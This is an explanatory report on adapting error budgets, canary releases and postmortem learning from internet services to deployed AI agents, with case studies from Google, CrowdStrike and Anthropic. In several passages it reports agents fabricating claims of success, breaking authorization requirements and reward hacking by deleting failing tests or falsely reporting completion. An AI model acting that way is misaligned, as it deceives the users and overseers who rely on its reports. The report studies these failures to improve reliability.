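# Error budgets for deployed AI agents, and learning from failures in real use

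## What it means to give an AI agent a budget for errors

An error budget is an agreed amount of failure that a service may accumulate before its operators must stop taking risks. Google's error budgets for internet services are the model for this practice. Their budget is 100% minus the reliability target, so a target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. Engineers now propose the same for AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026), for instance, derives an error budget from an agent's reliability target and makes the agent's autonomy depend on how much of the budget remains.

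Suppose a coding agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and gets 2% of them wrong. With a success target of 98%, those 200 failures use up its error budget exactly. Its developer could pay for a second check on every task and reduce the failures to 100. Or the developer could accept all 200, because some reveal problems that no test had found, and engineers or a training algorithm can use them to improve next month's agent. Should developers deliberately let small, recoverable failures happen in real use so that people or algorithms can learn from them? The answer depends on what the failures did, whether anyone could undo them, and who suffered them, not only on how many there were.

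### What counts as a failure

In this report, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, similarly defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them act. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until someone relies on it, an agent's wrong command takes effect when it runs. In production, meaning live use rather than testing, that command can affect real people's data.

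An agent fails when it does not do what the user asked for and wanted, or when it does something it had no permission to do. It can therefore complete a task and still fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts conduct that breaks requirements of authorization, honesty or reversibility as a failure in its own right. It cites experiments in which some chains of agents violated authorization requirements more often as the chains grew longer, even while they completed more tasks.

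A failed task can also look complete. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found fabricated success, meaning claims of completion with fake evidence, in 26% of failed runs. At that rate, agents would report 52 of the 200 failures as successes, and a developer who trusted those reports would put the error rate at about 1.5%. Developers often lack ground truth, the correct verdict on whether an action was right, when a failure should count against the budget.

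### Severity, recoverability and who bears the harm

Severity is the size of the harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates it by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether someone could have detected the problem beforehand. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements from 20,574 real coding sessions, which contained 16,118 episodes in which a programmer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 90.50% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. In 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 0.07% (eleven episodes) it did damage that was hard to reverse.

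If the same shares applied to the 200 failures, about 181 would waste somebody's time, 17 would break something a programmer can readily repair, and one every seven months or so would do damage that is hard to undo. These estimates are rough because an episode is not quite the same as a failed task, and the last one rests on only eleven cases. The language model that sorted the episodes agreed with human experts on severity only 64% of the time.

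A single failure rate hides this spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. The paper notes that aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The tolerable rate also depends on whether a person can catch the agent's errors before they have consequences. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that credit decisions and internal search should have separate error budgets even when they run on the same model.

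A failure is recoverable when someone can, in practice, undo its effects completely at a known cost. Doing this in practice is much harder than in principle. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using an agent system's recovery mechanisms, such as undo commands and saved checkpoints, on real work. Nineteen reports described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure; the rest were unclear. Of the 15 reports about rolling back the agent's own changes, only one described full success. People file reports when things break, so these figures are a poor guide to how often recovery fails, but the reports do show how it fails. For example, one user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work.

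Effects on outside systems are harder still to undo. Hapuarachchi examined 38 products and frameworks and found none that could compensate for what an agent had already done in someone else's system. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API appeared irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. Most such emails are presumably what the user wanted. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action may be higher than 0.8%, because one task can take fifty actions. If irreversible actions were spread at random, about a third of fifty-action tasks would include at least one. They surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share will differ.

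Errors also differ in whom they harm. A failed task may waste a user's afternoon, lose some of the data of the company that runs the agent, and leave a customer who has never heard of the agent with a wrong bill. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, most of the burden fell on the programmers using the agents. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those took explicit correction from the programmer. The agent's developer, who stands to gain most from the lessons, was usually not present.

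### Accepting failures, saving on prevention, seeking failures out

The developer of the coding agent may accept the 200 failures as a by-product. It has taken reasonable care, but the model is imperfect and some tasks go wrong. Nobody wanted these failures, and anything people learn from them is an unplanned benefit.

Accepting failures that could be prevented is a different attitude. Here the developer knows that a second check would stop 100 of the failures, but leaves it out because it would slow down all 10,000 tasks. An error budget ordinarily records this kind of decision by setting how many failures the developer will accept in exchange for speed.

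Or the developer may seek out failures by letting the agent try actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, which researchers call exploration. For example, the coding agent might restructure a user's database in an unfamiliar way when a proven way was available, making the user's task partly the developer's experiment.

An error budget of 200 is compatible with all of these, so a developer can easily defend one and practise another. Skipping a preventive check is reasonable if the check costs more than it saves. That reasoning doesn't justify exploration, because exploration exposes users to a risk they did not have before. What the developer learns from it has to be worth the added harm.

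### How a failure teaches

The simplest response to an incident is for people to read about it and fix something, such as an instruction, a permission, or a bug in a tool. According to Anthropic's engineers, teams that rely on this alone wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, repair it, and hope that nothing else got worse.

Developers can also turn a failure into a test, a recorded case that they run against later versions of the agent, so that those versions can fail it without hurting anyone. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began by making quick changes in response to feedback from staff and users. It later added tests, first for narrow matters such as file edits and then for broader behaviors such as over-engineering. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes a similar practice at the automation company Zapier, which turns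 feedback on agents built by its customers into reproducible tests.

Or the failure becomes a reward, a number that a training algorithm uses to change the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. This is reinforcement learning. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that higher-scoring actions become more likely in similar situations. In the simplest case, where each action gets its own score, the algorithm tries to raise

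J(θ) = E[R(s, a)],

the average reward R for the action a that a model with weights θ takes in situation s. Low scores are useful here for the same reason as high ones, since the algorithm needs both to know which way to move.

The average in that formula is taken over the current model's actions, so once the algorithm has changed the weights, earlier records describe an older model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) explain in *Position* that the standard way to compute the next update needs on-policy data, which come from the version about to be updated, and that older data go stale. A developer who trains this way on real use, as Cursor does with its coding models, therefore needs to deploy each new version and let it make its own attempts, including mistakes.

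Training can increase an agent's reward without producing the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage, a problem engineers call reward hacking. If the coding agent is rewarded when the tests pass, it can earn the reward by deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code. If it is rewarded when the user doesn't complain, it may earn the reward by confidently reporting a success that didn't happen. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of trouble per user message fell, while violated instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining trouble. They suggest, but did not test, that this may be because current rewards favour working code and finished tasks, and honest reporting is harder to score.

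Developers can also inspect and reverse some lessons more easily than others. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes saved memories, revised instructions and tested changes, all approved by a person, as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. It treats continual changes to the weights as a harder step, and partly a problem of trust. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives a reason for the distrust. Safety tests today examine a fixed model, and their results hold until the next release. If the model changes while people use it, the results may already be out of date.

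### When permitting a failure pays

Permitting a failure pays only if the expected value of what someone learns exceeds the expected harm. Let h be the harm from one failure and q the chance that it yields a usable lesson. Let c be the cost of acting on the lesson, and n the number of similar failures that the lesson prevents later. Then permitting the failure pays when

q(nh − c) > h.

Suppose the coding agent keeps saving files in the wrong folder, and a user loses half an hour each time. The chance of a lesson, q, is one half. The repair takes an engineer four hours and will spare 20 later users the same trouble. The left side is then three hours, compared with half an hour of harm. It would still be larger if q were much lower, as it may be in practice. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 26.85% of their episodes from the logs, and no one can learn from a failure that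 looks like a success until someone notices it.

Now suppose the agent deletes a customer's database, causing a loss of 1,000 hours. Assume that the lesson is certain and the repair again takes four hours. If that customer would otherwise have suffered an average of 0.1 more deletions, the lesson saves a net 96 hours, far less than the 1,000 lost. But the developer has 500 such customers, so the lesson prevents 50 deletions and saves nearly 50,000 hours, and by the formula the developer should let the deletion happen.

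This calculation has two flaws. First, the developer could probably have learned the same lesson by running the agent on a copy of the database, so the formula should count only what the developer could not have learned from a test. Second, the formula adds up hours across people, as if gains to 50 customers made up for the loss to one. The total might be a fair guide if that customer had agreed to the risk or the developer had paid for the damage in full, but it is a poor one when the developer benefits from the lesson and leaves the customer with the loss. This is a good reason to restrict the whole proposal to recoverable failures, since the losses they cause are limited and somebody can compensate for them.

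### Why the question is live

People disagree about how much a developer can learn without real use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that agents must keep learning from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they reason that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation and needs constant revision. Sutton calls the reliance on synthetic training data "a big mistake". The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and succeeded. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from reality, and that the agent could do this work itself.

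The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar position from the economics of training. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) observes that current methods work best where a developer can run thousands of identical attempts, which is impossible with an election or a court case. Patel argues that developers can learn only from deployment what goes on inside the organisations that use a model, what they use it for, and which mistakes it tends to make. Meanwhile, 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users and does nothing to improve the model. The essay also gives the opposing view that developers may never need to train these lessons into the weights if models become good enough at learning within one long session.

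These arguments support learning from real use, but they give much weaker support to permitting failures that a developer could have prevented. Two of the three things on Patel's list come as readily from successful tasks as from failed ones. Patel also points out that changing weights takes so much data that existing products learn a single skill from millions of users, and Javed says that an update from one example damages what the model already knows. Two hundred failures a month are therefore very few for changing weights, though they are enough for an engineer to learn from by reading them.

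Behdin and colleagues also want deployed systems to keep learning. They argue that a fixed model gets worse as the world changes around it, in reply to the objection that such a model is safer because its developer can test it thoroughly first. They recommend continuous monitoring, with an older policy kept in reserve. Their argument applies only where the developer still has a trustworthy reward signal, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. The developer may have no such signal for an agent that works alone for an hour and then reports that everything went well.

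## Google's error budgets for internet services

Google introduced error budgets to settle an argument between two groups of its engineers. Developers wanted to release new features quickly. The engineers who kept the services running, a job Google calls site reliability engineering (SRE), wanted fewer releases because changes can cause outages. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system.

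According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, managers judged developers largely on how fast they shipped and reliability engineers on how rarely the service failed. The developers also knew more about the risks in their own code, while the reliability engineers knew more about the state of the live service. The two groups argued about how much to test and how often to release. Most teams had reached an informal compromise, but nobody could show that it was the best one rather than just the result of one side's better negotiating.

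### Why 100% is the wrong target

Google's engineers think it is a mistake for almost any internet service to aim for no outages at all. One more step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before, and users won't notice it. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service that works 99.99% of the time from one that works 99.999%. Google's *Implementing SLOs* points out that a team that did reach 100% could keep it only by never changing the service again.

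In Google's example of the trade-off, a service earns $1 million and its engineers could raise its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% of requests would bring in $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. This calculation leaves out the harm to people whose requests fail. For business customers, Google partly addresses this with contracts that penalize it for missing a target, typically 99.9% a quarter. It gave YouTube a lower target after buying it in 2006, because the site was growing fast and new features mattered more.

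### From indicator to budget

To set a budget, the operators first choose a service level indicator (SLI), a measured quantity that stands for how well the service works. Google recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events, for example successful requests by total requests. The operators then set a service level objective (SLO), which is the target for that indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is what the objective leaves over:

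error budget = 1 − SLO.

An SLO of 99.9% over 30 days (43,200 minutes) allows 43.2 minutes of complete downtime. If the SLO is measured in requests, it allows 1,000 failures per million.

Operators also need to know how fast a service is using its error budget, because a monthly total comes too late to act on. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of a 30-day budget in an hour. Thirty days is 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. For a 99.9% objective, that means 1.44% of requests are failing. Under the same objective, a total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. A faulty version that fails every request but has reached only 1% of users burns the budget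 at a hundredth of that rate.

### What stops when the budget is spent

These numbers affect decisions only once people agree on how to act on them. Google wants product managers, developers and reliability engineers to approve both the SLO and a written error budget policy, which states what must be done when the budget runs out and who must do it. Users don't take part in this negotiation, and the product manager is supposed to know what they will tolerate.

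*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy for an imaginary mobile game with a budget of 1,000 errors per million requests. If the game exceeds its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its SLO. Developers must work on reliability if their code or procedures caused the excess errors. They may continue working on new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or another team's service whose owners have already frozen releases. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, here 200 errors per million requests, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority repair. If the parties disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

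The freeze applies only to releases, so the game stays online however far over budget it is. That makes sense where changes cause most failures, but a freeze would do less to restrain an AI agent, which can do damage without a new release.

Treynor Sloss wants teams to use the whole budget to launch features sooner. The policy does not ask them to fail on purpose. Failures result from moving faster, and teams learn something from them afterwards in the postmortem. Some engineers go a little further and look for ways to use leftover budget. SE Radio's *Alex Hidalgo on Implementing Service Level Objectives* (2023) covers how teams can do this, and Hidalgo's book on the subject treats a healthy budget as a sign that a team has room to experiment.

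### The Chubby outages

Google has also caused failures deliberately. Chubby is an internal service that helps programs on many machines coordinate, for instance by deciding which of them may change a shared file. Its global version ran copies in different parts of the world and almost never failed. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the SRE book, this reliability led engineers elsewhere in the company to assume that Chubby would always be available and to build services that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

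The reliability engineers therefore decided that Chubby should meet its SLO without greatly exceeding it. If real failures had not pushed availability below the target in a given quarter, they took Chubby down on purpose. Services that depended on it unreasonably then broke soon after their owners added the dependency, while the mistake was still fairly easy to correct.

The owners of those other services learned from the outages that Chubby could fail, and which of their own systems couldn't cope when it did. The outages were not meant to reveal faults in Chubby or to improve it, and no algorithm learned from them. They presumably also affected some members of the public, who were using products that turned out to need Chubby.

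The deliberate Chubby outages are a narrow precedent for allowing failures in production. The engineers chose the failure and its timing, and they could end it by switching Chubby back on, whereas a developer who lets an agent make mistakes doesn't choose which ones. The closest equivalent would be to switch an agent off for an afternoon, so that a company that relies on it finds out whether its staff can still do the work.

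### What the scheme assumes about failures

An error budget makes sense only if operators can count the failures and if the failures do about equal harm, end quickly, and have reversible effects. All four assumptions are roughly true for a web page that fails to load. The server returns an error code, the user tries again, and within a minute the page loads with no lasting harm.

Even for internet services, failures are harder to count when the server returns the wrong page. Google's worked example counts any response without a server error code as a success for availability, so engineers need separate checks for correctness. They can test the indicator by comparing it with user complaints. Google's chapter describes one day when users filed 40 support tickets but the service lost none of its error budget, and another when it lost 10% of its budget and drew five tickets. If an agent convincingly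 reports work it hasn't done, users may not complain until much later.

Google acknowledges that some failures matter more than others. A failed sign-up is worse than a failed background check for new email, and separate objectives for different kinds of request help account for that difference, though the company finds a plain success rate good enough in many cases. No success rate is a sensible way to manage a failure such as an address book showing one user's private contacts to another. Google would take the whole service down while engineers investigated, regardless of how much error budget remained.

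Google's example of how to set priorities with an error budget shows why reversibility matters. A faulty release runs for four hours before engineers revert it, and uses 13% of a four-week budget. A failed database server takes 20 hours to restore from backup and uses 65%. But the company has two or three bad releases a year and only one server failure in five years, so the releases use at least twice as much budget over time, and engineers should fix the release process first. This is good advice as long as the backup works. If the data had been lost for good, the budget might have recorded a similar number of failed requests and led to the same advice. After four weeks, the incident would no longer have counted against the budget, even though the customers' data was still missing.

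Error budgets also need plenty of traffic. If a service receives ten requests an hour, a 99.9% objective allows seven failures in 30 days, and a single failure uses up 13.9% of the budget. Google accepts that when such requests are valuable and can't be retried, it may be worth investigating every failure, and that an alert will then come too late. Many agents work under these conditions, doing a few long tasks a day, each of which matters to somebody.

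Treynor Sloss calls 100% the wrong reliability target but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. According to Google, the tolerable risk in safety-critical systems is usually part of the product's definition from the start, whereas at Google it is usually less clearly defined, so engineers and product managers have to work it out from business goals. A Google team that has trouble launching features may also choose to loosen its SLO and give itself a larger error budget, which the maker of a pacemaker presumably could not do.

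### Whether budgets change behaviour

The evidence that error budgets work is mostly testimony from people who run them. In Google's *In Conversation*, Treynor Sloss reports that, to his surprise, developers began to police one another, because nobody wants a colleague's badly tested feature to use up the budget a week before their own launch. He also says that launch freezes happen "very rarely". That fits his account, but freezes could also be rare because budgets are so generous that teams seldom exceed them, or because managers look for another way out when they do. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze the canonical response to a run of bad releases and adds that it can be seen as a last resort.

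The software company GitLab publishes its own detailed rules in *Engineering Error Budgets*. The target is 99.95%, which leaves each product group about 20 minutes of failure every 28 days. A group that overspends must put reliability ahead of new features, but there is no automatic freeze. Further restrictions may follow after three consecutive months of overspending. Managers can also grant exceptions for business reasons, and one group has had a temporary target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes, so it could focus on long-term work. GitLab also found that its limit on response times didn't suit every kind of request and raised the default to five seconds, so some requests that would have counted as failures now count as successes, with no change to the service.

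GitLab's example shows that a company can use error budgets routinely with softer penalties than Google's, but not that GitLab has fewer outages as a result. GitLab also has limited means of learning from failures. *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups* explains that the company keeps detailed logs for only seven days and coarser measurements after that. For most of the 28-day period, a team can therefore establish more easily that something failed than why it failed.

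Other companies have found the practice hard to adopt. A guest from Nobl9 on Google's SRE podcast called SLOs "fairly difficult to adopt in practice in enterprise", though Nobl9 sells software to make adoption easier and so has a commercial interest in calling it difficult. In *Reliability Engineering Mindset*, the engineers Majors and Ewerlöf (2025) discuss the gap between Google's ideals and ordinary practice, and see the value of SLOs largely in helping teams resist micromanagement. This benefits engineers and may or may not benefit users.

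### Whether small failures warn of large ones

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein raises the most serious objection for anyone who hopes to learn from small failures. His blog post *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) starts from an insurance study of workplace accidents. Heinrich reported in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the large ones. Hochstein thinks error budgets implicitly depend on the same belief. Minor incidents use up most of the budget because they are the most common, while near misses use none of it and a major incident exceeds it at once. If minor and major incidents have different causes, a team can stay within its budget for years without reducing its risk of a major incident.

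His counterexamples come from the safety literature. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig went six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010. One study of airlines found that carriers with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, and another study found a similar pattern in Finnish construction. None of these examples involves software, and the airline result has more than one explanation. Carriers that report more small incidents may pay more attention to them. In that case small failures do teach something, but a low count would be a bad sign, and an error budget rewards low counts.

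Hochstein would rather have engineers follow up odd signals, including near misses that no user noticed. He accepts that budgets can help where developers and operators are separate groups, which was Google's original problem. Google's own practice is a partial reply, since Treynor Sloss asks for postmortems of all significant incidents and especially values those about incidents that set off no alarm. Hidalgo argues that a budget gives people better data for discussing where work should go, which is a more modest claim than the one Hochstein attacks. Neither reply shows that staying within a budget makes a large incident less likely.

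Criticism has also come from inside Google. Desai (2019), in *The Map Is Not the Territory*, warned that SLOs rest on simplifying assumptions that fail for complex modern services and can lead to bad decisions. By 2024 Treynor Sloss himself had moved partly toward this view. In USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, he and his colleague Tim Falzone write that error budgets worked well for "largely stateless web services", which keep little data of their own between requests. Google's products now also face losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data, for which Treynor Sloss and Falzone want "error budgets of zero".

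Because a team can't wait for such losses to learn how to prevent them, Falzone and Treynor Sloss recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers map how the parts of a system control one another and look for states that could lead to a loss. Their example is a program that automatically cut the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. In 2021 it received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a cut. A safety delay of several weeks gave people time to intervene, but the system never alerted anyone, which resulted in a major outage. Nothing failed during those weeks, so there were no failures to count against an error budget. They report that similar analyses, each taking a few engineer-weeks, have since found hundreds of dangerous scenarios at Google before they caused an outage.

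## Canary releases: trying a new version on a few users first

Google's engineers expect some faults to get past every test, because a test environment is never identical to production. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering, therefore recommends a canary release. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version for a limited time and compare it with the old version before deciding whether to extend the rollout. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which succumbed to poisonous gas before people did.

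A canary release comes closer than an error budget to permitting small failures in order to learn from them. Engineers don't want the new version to fail, but they arrange the release so that any failure will be small and they will notice it.

### How a canary works

In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests. If it gets 5% of the traffic, the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point. This spares most users but makes the fault harder to see, because engineers may mistake the small rise for ordinary noise. They therefore measure the two versions separately. The part of the service still running the old version is the control group, and the canary's 20% error rate is obvious when compared with the control group's near-zero rate.

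The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. If engineers replace the whole service on Monday and compare it with the weekend before, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the new version or from people being back at work. Even a simultaneous comparison can mislead, because the two groups usually share databases and networks, so a bad canary may also damage the control group. If both get worse together, the comparison shows no difference. Google advises engineers to also check both groups against the service's fixed objectives.

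The canary must be large enough and run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night will miss them. But a team that releases 20 times a day can't run each canary for a week, and Google strongly advises against running several at once. If the service does long tasks, such as encoding a video, the canary should last at least as long as one task. The same would apply to an agent that works on a task for several hours.

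Google suggests comparing no more than about a dozen measurements, starting with the indicators that the team already uses for its objectives. Engineers must decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. If the limit is too strict, they will reject good versions and may start to ignore the canary, and if it is too loose, bad versions will pass. A release can also go through stages, in which engineers first check a very small group for obvious problems such as crashes, then use subtler measurements on larger groups. When the canary does clearly worse than the control group, software can automatically stop the release and restore the old version, or call an engineer.

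*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovich works at Waze.

### A/B tests and unseen copies

A canary resembles an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions to compare results, but it has a different purpose. *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains that a canary is meant to detect faults and should finish within minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test tests a hypothesis, such as whether a new design increases sales, and may need days to collect enough data. An A/B test can also favour a bad version, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

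Engineers can avoid exposing users to the new version by sending it copies of real requests and discarding its answers. Google calls this traffic teeing. It uses none of the error budget and works well for a service that only answers questions. It is riskier for a service that acts, because discarding the service's answers doesn't undo its actions. Google gives a similar warning about artificial test traffic, which might cause a billing system to charge real customers. A coding agent tested this way would need its own copy of the user's files, and its conversation would soon stop making sense because the user would be replying to the other version.

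### What a canary costs

Engineers can work out in advance how much of the error budget a canary may use:

share of budget spent = (traffic share × error rate × duration / period) / (1 − SLO).

The error rate here covers only the errors that the new version adds. Suppose a service has a 99.9% objective over 30 days (720 hours), and a canary gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests for one hour. The canary uses (0.05 × 0.20 × 1/720) / 0.001, or about 1.4%, of the error budget. A full release of the same version would use about 28% in that hour.

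This comparison assumes that traffic is steady and that engineers notice the fault equally quickly in both cases. If they need 20 hours to notice it in 5% of the traffic, the canary uses as much of the error budget as a full release that they reverse after one hour.

Google observes that a sufficiently small canary can run all the time. If a service with a 99.9% objective actually succeeds 99.95% of the time, its operators could permanently send 0.05% of requests to versions that always fail and still just about meet the objective. Whether that is acceptable depends on how they choose the requests, which the error budget doesn't show. Failures spread at random would be a rare nuisance for everybody, but if the same users always got the failing version, the service would be useless to them.

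### Why small canaries miss rare failures

If a failure strikes each task independently with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that strikes one task in 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a canary of 1,000 tasks. About nine times out of ten, the engineers would see nothing wrong and release the version to everyone.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact calculation. With 95% confidence, the highest rate p compatible with no events among n patients satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example.

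For the coding agent with 10,000 tasks a month, a 5% canary covers 500 tasks a month. To show with 95% confidence that a new version deletes a database in fewer than one task in 10,000, its developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a deletion, which would take five years. No developer would wait that long, and if the true rate were one in 10,000, the full release would delete about one database a month. Each deletion would count as just one of the 200 failures in the agent's monthly budget.

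The canary is too small to reliably detect even some fairly common problems. If the new version failed 3% of tasks instead of 2%, the developer could expect 15 failures in a month of canary tasks instead of 10. But a version that was no worse than the old one would also produce 15 or more failures about 8% of the time.

A larger canary finds rare failures sooner, but only because it exposes more people to them. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 tasks first appears after 10,000 tasks on average, whatever share of traffic the canary receives, and someone has to suffer it before anyone can learn from it. A canary is therefore a bad way to discover severe failures, such as an agent deleting databases.

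The rule of three also assumes that engineers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If engineers notice only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(dn). For example, if they notice one failure in ten, seeing none in 1,000 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

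### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update to the data this software uses to recognise attacks, and their computers began to crash. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

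CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Each version went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update skipped these stages because it was data rather than code, and CrowdStrike designed this kind of update to reach customers quickly when new threats appeared.

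CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to check against them. In the company's tests and in the first rules it sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the rules sent in July required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

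CrowdStrike had sent out four such rules in March and April without trouble, and it lists this record among its reasons for trusting the July ones. The record was very weak evidence that the July rules were safe, because none of the earlier rules used the 21st field. The rule of three works only if the new case resembles the earlier ones, and a new version of an agent may likewise do things that earlier versions never did.

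A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, since affected machines crashed soon after they received the update. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 0.1% of the eight million, about 8,000 machines would have crashed. Its engineers would have needed to watch for machines that stopped sending data, because a crashed computer can't report an error.

Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) acknowledged that some were still crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online. The cost formula assumes that errors stop when engineers restore the old version. That assumption was badly wrong here and would be wrong for many of an agent's actions. For example, restoring the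 previous version of a coding agent does not bring back files that the new version deleted.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates to canaries first, then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can now decide when and where to install them. The company also added tests that put a specific value in every field. One such test would have revealed the fault by crashing a machine in the laboratory, so the company could have learned almost as much about the fault without eight million other machines failing.

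### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic was already using canaries when three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made the models' answers worse for several weeks. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

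The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips, and could make a model discard the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The first repairs came between 2 and 4 September, and the last were due to reach all users by 18 September.

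For its first 24 days, the routing fault was much like an accidental canary release, with a small share of traffic going to a worse version of the service. Claude had millions of users, so the engineers had plenty of data, but they had no measurement that clearly showed the difference. Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had deployed changes to small canary groups first. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Failures are easier to measure in Google's example, because the server returns an error code each time it fails.

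User complaints increased during August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish the increase from the usual variation. Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Similarly, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using unsolicited reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Complaints can still help engineers find a cause, and in *Model output quality* (2025) Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also had different symptoms on different types of hardware, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the surge with that day's routine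 change.

The share of misrouted requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even if the routing had been random and the share had stayed at 0.8%, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of meeting the fault. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than others. Engineers designing a canary can assign each request separately, which exposes many people to the new version occasionally, or assign whole users, which limits the exposure to fewer people but sends all their requests to it.

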